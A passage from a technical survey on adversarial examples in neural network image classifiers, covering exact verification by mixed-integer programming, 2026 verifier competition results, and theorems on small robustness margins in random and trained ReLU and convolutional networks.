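A fixed budget makes the problem easier still. With a budget of 1.4, inputs range only from 0.6 to 3.4, so the first neuron is stable. The relaxed score has a minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.6. Since this is positive, a single linear program proves that no adversarial example exists within 1.4.

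On real data too, the search solves far fewer subproblems than there are combinations of active and inactive neurons. Rambau and Richter's clothing classifiers have 24 hidden neurons, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. Finding a provably minimal adversarial example for one picture and one wrong class took 146 to 1,368 subproblems and 3 to 16 seconds. The search did not require pixel values to be whole numbers.

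Current verifiers keep the branching but usually replace the linear-programming solver with linear bounds that take less computation and that a graphics processor can compute for many subproblems at once. Some split the range of an input instead of a neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 worked this way.

### The first exact result for a full test set

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine exactly what share of test images an MNIST classifier could be made to misclassify within a given perturbation budget. Their network had 4,804 ReLUs and was trained to be robust. At a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest as robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any change, so about 2.5% of the images were classified correctly but had an adversarial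 example in the sense used here.

Before this, the figure was known only to lie between 4.11%, where a standard gradient attack succeeded, and 5.82%, the best earlier upper bound. The gap was much wider for a network of the same design trained for a budget of 0.4. The attack succeeded on 39.22% of images and the earlier upper bound was 62.49%, while the exact figure was 48.98%. The attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for almost 10% of images. Tjeng and colleagues found that it was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget.

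At a budget of 0.1, finding the exact answer took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, and the median image needed no branching. Much of this speed came from using the budget to limit the range of each neuron. Computing the ranges over all possible images instead raised the average to 58 seconds.

The number of unstable neurons predicted the solving time better than the total number did:

| Training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Mean time per image | Share of images with an adversarial example or error |
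|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, smaller network | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| On attacked inputs, same design | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Certified, larger network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73% to 2.74% |
| Certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36% to 30.81% |

The ranges are due to images on which the solver reached its 20-minute limit. The 500-neuron network was the hardest of the four, although it was by far the smallest. The solver eliminated about seven of the nine wrong classes in advance for the 48,064-neuron network, but none for the 500-neuron one. For getting exact answers, how a network is trained therefore matters more than how large it is.

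### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Many concerned adversarial examples, and others control systems or databases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 witnesses. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

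These are the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved | Typical time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | about 2 s or less |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 9 to 26 s for fifteen, about 18 min for three |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 1 s for a witness, 20 to 40 s for most proofs |
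| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 1 s for a witness, about 19 s for most proofs |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 1 to 60 s |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some instances allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller than VGG-16, but they contain softmax and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the last three benchmarks removed images that a simple method could certify, so the share of instances solved would be higher on ordinary test images.

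One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, in about a second each. This result deserves caution because the benchmark's creators had filtered out images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark would probably not have exposed a faulty verifier that always returned "none exists".

Timeouts remain common on image classifiers trained specifically for certification. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or about 5%. Kaulen then selected 60 questions for the competition, many chosen because they were hard, and the winner solved 38 of them.

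Even a modest share of timeouts can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. Two of the six networks were trained on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 2/255. The standard version had a certified robust accuracy of 66.04% and timed out on 6.58% of images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. The wider version had a certified robust accuracy of 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network's lower certified accuracy may mean that it is less robust, or only that it is harder to verify.

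### Whether an exact example survives retraining

A minimal adversarial example is computed for one set of weights, which retraining changes. Rambau and Richter tested whether such an example still works after retraining, using two notions of distance between networks of the same design. The inner distance is the size of the difference between their weights and biases. The outer distance is the difference between their class probabilities, integrated over all possible inputs. Because this integral cannot be computed exactly, they estimated it from 50 training images.

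Two networks can have a small outer distance but a large inner distance. When Rambau and Richter trained five networks from scratch on the same data, the outer distances from the original were 0.11 to 0.15, but the inner distances were roughly 890 to 970. Retraining existing networks for one more round on a single image gave inner distances below 0.1 and changed test accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points.

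They took one picture from each of the ten classes in the clothing data set Fashion-MNIST and chose a wrong class for each. For every picture they computed three adversarial examples. The first had to fool only the original network. The second also had to fool five copies with slightly altered weights, at an inner distance of 0.05. The third had to fool the original and five networks trained from scratch. The mixed-integer program covers six networks at once by repeating the neuron variables for each network while using one shared input.

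They then tried each example on 15 fresh networks of either kind. Averaged over the ten pictures, these shares of the networks gave the chosen wrong answer:

| Networks the example was built to fool | Slightly altered weights | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 100% | 6% |
| Original and five altered copies | 100% | 6% |
| Original and five trained from scratch | 100% | 42% |

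Small changes to the weights made no difference, even to the ordinary examples. Rambau and Richter attribute this to the slack left by the 20% lead and to the fact that a network's scores vary continuously with its weights. Nearly all the ordinary examples failed to produce the chosen wrong class in networks trained from scratch. These networks gave some other wrong answer in another 38% of cases. Rambau and Richter don't count these as successes, and networks with about 85% accuracy might have misclassified some of the original pictures anyway.

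The 6% shows only that one particular adversarial input usually stops working after retraining. It is not evidence that retraining removes adversarial examples, because the new network may have its own adversarial example just as close to the picture. Checking this would require running the program again on the new weights.

The third set of examples supports a stronger claim about existence, because for each of the ten pictures the solver found a single input that fooled all six separately trained networks. The total change needed was 1.2 to 2.3 times the minimum for fooling the original network alone. Finding these shared examples took much longer, from five minutes to more than eight hours per picture.

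## Proving existence by construction in networks with random weights

An exact solver's result applies only to one input of one network. A theorem can cover many networks if it makes an assumption about their weights. The simplest assumption is that the weights are random, as they usually are before training, with each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. An untrained network's outputs are meaningless, so there is no correct class to compare them with. The theorems prove that the robustness margin is small compared with the length of the input, and most also give a step that crosses the decision boundary.

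### Random linear functions

Take f(x) = w·x with d inputs, where every entry of w is a standard normal draw. For a fixed x, the score is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x‖. The gradient is w itself, and its length is close to √d. Since the margin of a linear classifier is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient, it is typically about

‖x‖ / √d.

With d = 10,000, as in a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, a change of about 1% of the image's length flips the sign. The margin is below 2% in 95% of draws and below 0.1% in only about 8%.

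In high dimensions, a random weight vector w is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input x, so x lies almost in the plane w·x = 0 that separates the two classes.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales the score and the gradient by the same factor, so the scale can be chosen for convenience. The usual choice is weights with variance 1/d and an input of length √d, whose entries then have a typical size of 1. On this scale the score, the gradient and the margin are all around 1, so the margin is about 1/√d of the input's length. The margin is also small in the maximum norm. With d = 10,000, changing every entry by about 0.0125 is typically enough to change the classification.

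### Three conditions that are enough

A network is not linear, but it only has to be nearly linear over the short distance to the boundary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduce the argument to three conditions. For an input x with a positive score and two constants a and C:

- the score at x is at most a;
- the gradient at x has length at least C;
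- within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

Now follow the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C, correcting the direction continuously (a procedure known as gradient flow). The path never leaves the region that the third condition covers, so the gradient along it always has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. The score therefore falls by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3.

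The score started at a or less, so it ends at −a/3 or less, and its sign has flipped. If the score starts out negative, the same argument works in the direction that increases the score.

Correcting the direction is unnecessary. Along the straight line from x against the gradient, the slope can differ from its starting value by at most C/3, so it is also at least 2C/3 downhill. One gradient computation and one step are therefore enough. The bound of C/3 is stricter than necessary, since any fraction of C below a half would still bring the score below zero.

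For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2, the conditions hold at some inputs and fail at others. At x = 0.6 the score is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the third condition concerns inputs within 0.2 of x. The slope is 1 at all of these inputs, so the argument applies. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the second condition fails for every C, even though there is a boundary at a distance of 1.5.

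### Bounds on both sides from the curvature

For a smooth score, the same reasoning limits the margin from below as well as from above. Let s be the positive score at x, let g be the length of the gradient there, and suppose the gradient never changes by more than B per unit of distance. By Taylor's theorem, the score at x + δ then differs from the linear prediction s + ∇f(x)·δ by at most B‖δ‖²/2. Two things follow:

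- A step of length r straight against the gradient brings the score to s − gr + Br²/2 or lower. An adversarial example therefore exists within r if gr − Br²/2 > s.
- No change of length r or less can bring the score below s − gr − Br²/2. None therefore exists within r if gr + Br²/2 < s.

The first test is useful for r up to g/B. Beyond that, the curvature term grows faster than the linear one, and a longer step guarantees less. Solving both for r gives

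(√(g² + 2Bs) − g)/B ≤ margin ≤ (g − √(g² − 2Bs))/B.

With s = 0.5, g = 2 and B = 1, the margin lies between 0.236 and 0.268. The linear estimate s/g is 0.25, and both bounds approach it as B goes to zero.

The upper bound exists only if the curvature is small enough that g² exceeds 2Bs, which in this example means B below 4. With B = 5 there may be no boundary, because the score could be 0.5 − 2t + 2.5t², where t is the distance moved against the gradient, and this never falls below 0.1. The lower bound shrinks as B grows but holds for every B, so training can use it as a condition for robustness.

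The three conditions are stricter than necessary for a smooth score. They hold if the curvature is at most C²/(6a), which is 4/3 in this example, although a limit of 4 would be enough. They are useful because they limit the total change in the gradient, not its rate. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so no finite B bounds the curvature, but the proof still works if the jumps add up to less than C/3.

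### Why a random network is nearly linear

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, work out the relevant sizes for a network with one hidden layer of k neurons:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x).

Here ψ is the activation function (ReLU in the earlier examples), and each a_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum has k terms of typical size 1 and random sign, so its magnitude is about √k. The factor in front cancels this, leaving a score of around 1 in magnitude. A similar calculation gives a gradient of length around 1.

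If ψ is smooth, the curvature is much smaller. In any one direction u, neuron i contributes in proportion to (w_i·u)², which is about 1/d, and random signs again keep the sum at that size. The curvature is larger in the worst direction than in a typical one because the number of directions to control is exponential in d. This raises the bound by a factor of about √d, to 1/√d (ignoring logarithms).

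For example, if all the constants are exactly 1 and d = 10,000, then s = 1, g = 1 and B = 0.01, and the two-sided bound puts the margin between 0.995 and 1.005, for an input of length 100. The function may be complicated at distances comparable to 100, but the boundary is so much closer that this doesn't affect the margin.

For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that switch on or off. If d = 10,000, a given change of length 1 switches any particular neuron with probability at most about 4%, so most of the gradient's terms stay the same. The same must hold for all changes of that length at once, including those an attacker picks after seeing the weights. They therefore prove it for a fine grid of changes, and show separately that few neurons can switch between a grid point and its surroundings.

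### Fully connected networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first proof of this kind for Euclidean distance. Its theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Gradient flow flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. Gradient descent also works if the steps are small enough.

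The proof shows that the gradient stays long, not that it stays nearly constant. On the usual scale the score is at most √ln d with high probability, so it is enough for the gradient's norm to exceed some constant c at every point within √ln d / c of the input. The gradient of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices after deleting the columns that belong to inactive neurons. If a random matrix has many more columns than rows, it can lose a large share of its columns and still map the unit ball onto a set that contains a smaller ball of fixed radius, so the norm of a product of such matrices stays above a positive constant. This step requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before it.

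Part of their argument involves no randomness. It shows that gradient flow succeeds for any weights with this property and bounded spectral norms, provided that enough neurons are clearly active at the input and the score is not too large. Someone could in principle check these conditions on a given network, but this is impractical because the property concerns every sufficiently large subset of columns, and there are exponentially many such subsets.

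Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for shrinking layers, though only for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activations, their theorem allows any width less than exponential in d. For ReLU, it requires a width between roughly d log² d and exp(d^0.24), so neither paper covers widths near d. With probability at least 1 − γ, a single gradient step of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ) produces an adversarial example. For ReLU, the step can follow Σ a_i w_i instead of the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on x, so the same direction, up to sign, works for different inputs.

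They also tested random ReLU networks of various sizes, searching along the gradient for the smallest step that flips the output's sign. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, all 10,000 samples flipped. That figure alone is weak evidence at the smallest sizes, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, a length of about 14, while an input with 50 entries has length 7. The better evidence is that the average step needed stayed about the same as d and k grew, so it shrank relative to the input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but needed larger d and k before every sample flipped.

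Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. With probability at least 1 − δ, one gradient step flips the sign, and its length relative to the input is at most

c √(log(1/δ) / d),

where c grows exponentially with depth. The widths may rise and fall from layer to layer, as long as the narrowest, counting the input, exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The proof compares the gradients at two nearby inputs layer by layer. The narrowest layer so far is the important one, because everything after it depends on that few numbers, and the grid of nearby points needs to cover only that many dimensions.

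Requiring a power of a logarithm is mild asymptotically, but the exponent in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and the most favorable value for the unspecified constant, a network with equal widths would need about 10^780 neurons per layer. The theorem therefore establishes how the margin scales as networks grow, while the evidence for networks small enough to build comes from the experiments by Bubeck and colleagues.

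The restriction to fixed depth matters, because Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the depth is at least d³ and the layers are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 the score has the same sign for every input except zero. Such a network has no adversarial examples at any distance. This happens because a wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after the first layer and about 60 after the second, and after very many layers the angle is nearly zero. This robustness is useless, since the network gives every input the same answer. The paper leaves open how the margin changes between fixed depth and depth d³.

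*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. That limit mattered because much of the theory of neural networks concerns infinitely wide networks, and the earlier theorems left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. The paper showed that they are not. Its result covers networks with one or more hidden layers and almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. The step again follows the gradient, and its length relative to the input is 1/√d times a factor that must grow with d but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

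Montanari and Wu need to show only that the function is nearly linear along the line that the step follows, not in the whole region around x as in the earlier proofs. The difficulty is that this line depends on the same random weights as the function. For networks with one hidden layer, they solve this by splitting each first-layer weight vector w_i into components parallel and perpendicular to x. The slopes of the neurons depend only on the values w_i·x, which are independent of the perpendicular components. The proof can therefore fix these values and treat the perpendicular components as fresh random draws.

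For general activations, the theorem gives no rate at which the probability of success approaches 1. A second theorem, for one hidden layer and activations with bounded slope, gives a slow rate. Its bound on the probability of failure includes a term proportional to d^(−1/4), so reducing this term tenfold requires 10,000 times as many inputs.

The scale of the input also matters when the activation is not ReLU. Montanari and Wu give the example of ReLU(t − 1), which is zero for every t up to 1. If the input is much shorter than √d, no neuron receives a value near 1, so the score is exactly zero and a small change to the input does not affect it. The small network has the same problem on its flat stretch at x = 2.

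### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. The weights are then not independent across the layer, so the proofs above don't apply.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves existence without the gradient, using the fact that in high dimensions a region covering a fixed share of a sphere comes close to almost every point of the sphere. Rotating the input at every position in the same way is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights, and a rotation doesn't change the distribution of those weights. A fixed input can therefore be treated as a random point on a sphere-like surface. If the regions where the score is positive and where it is negative each cover a fair share of that surface, almost every point is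 close to both.

With an odd activation, meaning ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), the network satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so the two shares are equal. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The remaining layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as their activations are odd and their weights are independent of the first layer's. Depth isn't a problem because an odd function can't give every input the same sign. ReLU networks need a separate proof for the shares, which requires fixed depth and a number of channels (values per position) well above the logarithm of the input's size.

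For odd activations and d channels, the proof shows non-constructively that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), an adversarial example exists within a distance of τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length from the input. For a probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9, so with 10,000 channels the distance is about 11% of the input's length. The paper has a better bound for typical inputs, but neither bound is useful for colour photographs, which have only three channels.

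Daniely and Mehalel improve on both points. Their distance depends on the total number of entries N, the number of channels times the number of positions. For an input with 100 channels at 100 positions, this changes the general rate from 1/√100 to 1/√10,000, or from 10% to 1% ignoring constants. They also show that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 0.95. But they assume fixed depth, a smooth activation (which excludes ReLU), a large number of positions, and a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer.

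The constants are again large. The theorem guarantees a step of bounded length for an input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. With one convolutional layer, the values in the proof give a bound of about 14,700. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a length of at most 1,732, so the guarantee is informative only for far larger inputs.

### Bounding the singular values of a random convolution

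The third condition, that the gradient hardly changes, is the hard one to prove for a convolutional network. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change by a product of three factors. One is the largest entry of the gradient with respect to any layer, which goes to zero as the number of positions grows. Another is how much the slopes of the activations change. The last depends on the spectral norm of each layer's matrix, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch any vector.

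The standard way to bound the spectral norm of a matrix with independent random entries is to lay a fine grid over all directions, show that the matrix is very unlikely to stretch any one grid direction by much, and add up the failure probabilities. This method fails when applied directly to a convolution. With P positions and d channels, the grid needs a number of points exponential in P·d. But because the convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, the method only guarantees that the failure probability for each grid point is exponentially small in d, and these bounds add up to far more than 1.

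A Fourier decomposition solves this. In the simplest case, with two positions and one channel, the convolution is the matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, p). It multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1) by p + q and the alternating pattern (1, −1) by p − q, so its singular values are |p + q| and |p − q|. In general, if the positions wrap around at the edges, a convolution turns an input of one frequency into an output of the same frequency. The large matrix therefore splits into separate blocks, one for each frequency (a frequency and its mirror image share a block), and its singular values are those of all the blocks.

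Each block acts on a space of at most 2d dimensions, so its grid needs only a number of points exponential in d. The proof then runs as follows:

- For one grid direction, the output at each position is a normal random vector, and its length exceeds a fixed multiple of its typical value with probability exponentially small in d.
- Summing the squared lengths over all positions bounds the stretch in that direction by a constant, because each part of the input contributes equally often.
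- Adding the failure probabilities over the grid and the positions still leaves a small total. The bound then extends from the grid to every direction in the block at the cost of a slightly larger constant.
- The probability that a block fails is at most 0.01/P. There are P frequencies, so all blocks succeed together with probability at least 0.99.

The paper's final constants place every singular value between 0.05 and 30. The upper limit requires only that there be at most twice as many output channels as input channels and enough channels relative to log P. The lower limit requires 20,000 times as many input channels as output channels, but the theorem on adversarial examples doesn't use it.

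### How the results compare

All distances in this table are Euclidean and relative to the length of the input, with constants omitted.

| Result | Network and activation | Widths | Distance | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed depth, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, times a logarithmic factor | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also above d log² d | 1/√d | One gradient step |
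| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed depth, ReLU | Narrowest above a power of the logarithm of the widest | 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more hidden layers, almost any activation | No upper limit | 1/√d, times a slowly growing factor | One gradient step |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* | Convolutional; odd activation at any depth, or ReLU at fixed depth | No upper limit | 1/√(channels), with a logarithmic factor for ReLU | None |
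| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth | Channels can't grow much between layers | 1/√(all entries) | One gradient step |

### What "with high probability" leaves out

All these theorems fix the input x before drawing the weights at random. The probability is over that draw, so the conclusion may not hold for a particular network.

The order can be partly reversed. Daniely and Schacham point out that if the inputs come from any distribution that doesn't depend on the weights, most random networks have a nearby adversarial example for most inputs. If each input has one with probability 0.95, then on average at most 5% of inputs lack one, so at most 10% of networks can lack one for half or more of the inputs.

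The result can't be extended from most inputs to all inputs. In the linear case, the input x = w has score ‖w‖² and margin ‖w‖, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is as long as the input itself. Every random linear function has such an input. Conversely, any input is this robust if the weights point in its direction, though random draws almost never produce such weights. Training depends on the inputs, so this argument doesn't settle whether training produces them.

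For a particular network, the constructive theorems are most useful as a test. One gradient computation gives the direction, and one more run of the network shows whether a step in that direction changes the classification. If it changes within the perturbation budget, the altered input proves that an adversarial example exists, however the weights were chosen. If it doesn't, the theorems give no certified radius, and the two-sided bound gives one only if the network's curvature can also be bounded.

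## Whether the proofs carry over to trained networks

The theorems about random weights don't establish the same results for trained networks, because training fits the weights to the inputs. A theorem about trained networks has to be based on how training sets the weights.

Many settings of the weights usually fit the same training data, and their robustness margins can differ greatly. A training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. Researchers mostly study implicit bias to explain why trained networks do well on new inputs, but it can also explain why their robustness margins are small.

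### A large score margin with a small robustness margin

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Each training input x_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1. They analyze training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)) or the similar logistic loss. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Only the direction matters for robustness, because multiplying all weights and biases by α multiplies the score f(x) by α² without changing the predicted class.

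Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had identified the possible limits. Once the network classifies every training input correctly, gradient flow converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ lists all the weights and biases. (Such a point need not be an optimum.) The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score margin of at least 1. For a linear classifier without a bias this also maximises the robustness margin, which is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. With a hidden layer, some ways of saving on weights make the network less robust.

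Suppose there are d training inputs of length √d, each along its own axis, and half are positive. With d = 10,000, each input has length 100. All three of these networks give every example a score margin of exactly 1:

| Network | ‖θ‖² | Change that flips a positive example |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, each with bias −1 | 20,004 | at least 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 10,001 | about 1.4 |
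| One neuron per class, no biases | 3 | about 1 |

Vardi and colleagues use the first two networks as their illustration. In the first, the bias keeps each neuron inactive except near its own example. Removing the biases halves ‖θ‖², but at any given example, all the other neurons are then exactly at their thresholds, and a change spread thinly over all the negative examples' axes activates 5,000 neurons at once. The third network reduces ‖θ‖² much further by letting all the examples of a class share a neuron, and it is the least robust.

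The theorem makes three assumptions about the m training examples:

- every input has length √d;
- each class makes up at least a fixed fraction c of the examples;
- m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

Then at every KKT point, a single vector z = η Σ y_i x_i, for some positive η, can change the predicted class of every example. Subtracting z from any positive example takes the score to −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example takes it to 1 or higher. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c.

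If the inputs are almost perpendicular and m is proportional to d, the length of z stays bounded as d grows, while the inputs have length √d. For random inputs, the theorem covers only about √d examples, and z has length around d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. But a robust network of the same kind exists in both cases. If no inner product between two different inputs exceeds qd in absolute value, with q below 1, a network with one neuron per example is robust to every change of length up to (1 − q)√d/4.

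The proof uses the fact that, at a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs. Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting a multiple of Σ y_i x_i can't raise the input to any neuron that counts towards the positive class, and it raises the inputs to the neurons that count towards the negative class. Some of these negative-class neurons may be inactive at first, so the first part of the change brings them to their thresholds. The rest raises their total output by at least 2, which is enough to take the score from 1 to −1.

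The direction of z depends only on the training data, so the same direction works against every such network trained to the limit on those data, whatever its width or starting weights. This fits the common observation that an adversarial change found for one network often works against another.

The theorem covers only training inputs, and only a small number of them. An extension allows a data set of any size, provided that the examples with the smallest score margin meet the assumptions. Vardi and colleagues also tested larger sets of random inputs with random labels, with input dimension d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for d = 1,000). At least 92% of the examples ended within 10% of the smallest score margin. A single change much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of these, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no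 difference. The limit on the number of examples therefore looks like a weakness of the proof. But the networks could not learn anything from random labels that would help on new inputs, so these experiments don't show whether a network that classifies new inputs accurately can be this fragile.

### Weights that training never changes

Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST's 784-pixel images, and 216 do so for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. They study the ideal case where all the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, leaving ℓ of the d dimensions unused. They train only the first layer, which has no biases.

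The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so every update lies in the subspace they span. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to this subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. It doesn't affect the score on the training inputs, but it does affect the score when an attacker adds a perpendicular change to an input.

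For an input in the subspace with k of the m neurons active, and starting weights of variance 1/d, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). This is about 0.35 if half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused. A large gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore gives an explicit change of length at most

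8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons that push the score towards the other class. Its direction combines the perpendicular weights of all the neurons, active or not, so it is the same for every input. Such a change is clearly an adversarial one, since it brings the input no closer to any real example of the other class.

The second theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 784 pixels and data in 32 dimensions, this allows at most three hidden neurons. For networks of ordinary width, the evidence comes from the gradient bound and the experiments.

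The cause suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, since reducing their standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings the perpendicular gradient down to at most 1/√d with high probability. The other is to add a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights, which multiplies their perpendicular part by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. Training on the data doesn't increase this part again, so if ηλ is 0.001, 10,000 steps reduce it to about 0.005% of its starting value.

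Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of three-layer networks, using MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions and a 28-dimensional sphere inside 784 dimensions. They attacked 200 points with a standard gradient method. The distance the attack needed grew for perpendicular changes and for unrestricted ones, but hardly changed for changes within the subspace. The adversarial change found by Vardi and colleagues lies within the subspace, because at a KKT point every weight vector is a combination of training inputs.

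*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, and extends the analysis to other deep networks. It derives an upper bound on how far an attack can move the output, which grows with the size of the starting weights and the number of training epochs. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the network is becoming less robust. This one also contains a factor of 2^t for every layer after t epochs, though a version for small step sizes grows more slowly. The experiments, in which the choice of starting weights made differences of up to 50% under attack, are better evidence.

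### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) answers the question that the random labels left open. It extends the result of Vardi and colleagues to clustered data and proves that gradient flow produces networks that are accurate on new inputs but not robust, even though robust networks exist.

Suppose the task is to tell even digits from odd ones. Each digit is a cluster, but the labels give only the class. In the mathematical version there are K clusters, whose centres μ_k have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and the inputs are scattered closely around the centres. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a ReLU network with small starting weights ends up, apart from its scale, close to

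F(x) = ReLU(Σ₊ μ_k·x) − ReLU(Σ₋ μ_k·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative clusters. This is the network with one neuron per class again.

At a positive centre the score is 1. Moving a distance t away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones equally lowers the score by √K · t, so the predicted class changes just beyond t = 1/√K. With K = 100 clusters, that distance is 0.1. The centres are √2 apart, so a classifier could have a margin of about half that distance, or 0.71.

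Min and Vidal attribute the averaging to early training, when small weights change direction before they grow much. Every example that activates a ReLU neuron pulls on it equally, so the neuron turns towards the average of its class and then grows in that direction.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. After a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, each neuron's weight vector is close to an equally weighted sum of the centres in its class. The k centres are scaled to length √d, so the best possible margin is of order √d, but changes to the input of order √(d/k) are enough to reduce accuracy to almost zero.

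The theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order k^10 and the number of examples at least k^7. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li and colleagues found the same averaging for ten clusters with only 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so these requirements are probably far stricter than necessary.

### Finer labels

Li and colleagues also trained on labels that name the cluster, such as the digit itself instead of "even" or "odd". They get a two-class answer by adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. They prove that this training aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the two-class answer withstands changes to the input of order √d, the best possible order.

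Training on cluster labels does not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that fits these labels almost perfectly but can still be fooled by perturbations of size √(d/k), because each of its weight vectors combines one cluster centre with the sum of the centres in its class. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias favours robustness when the labels separate the clusters.

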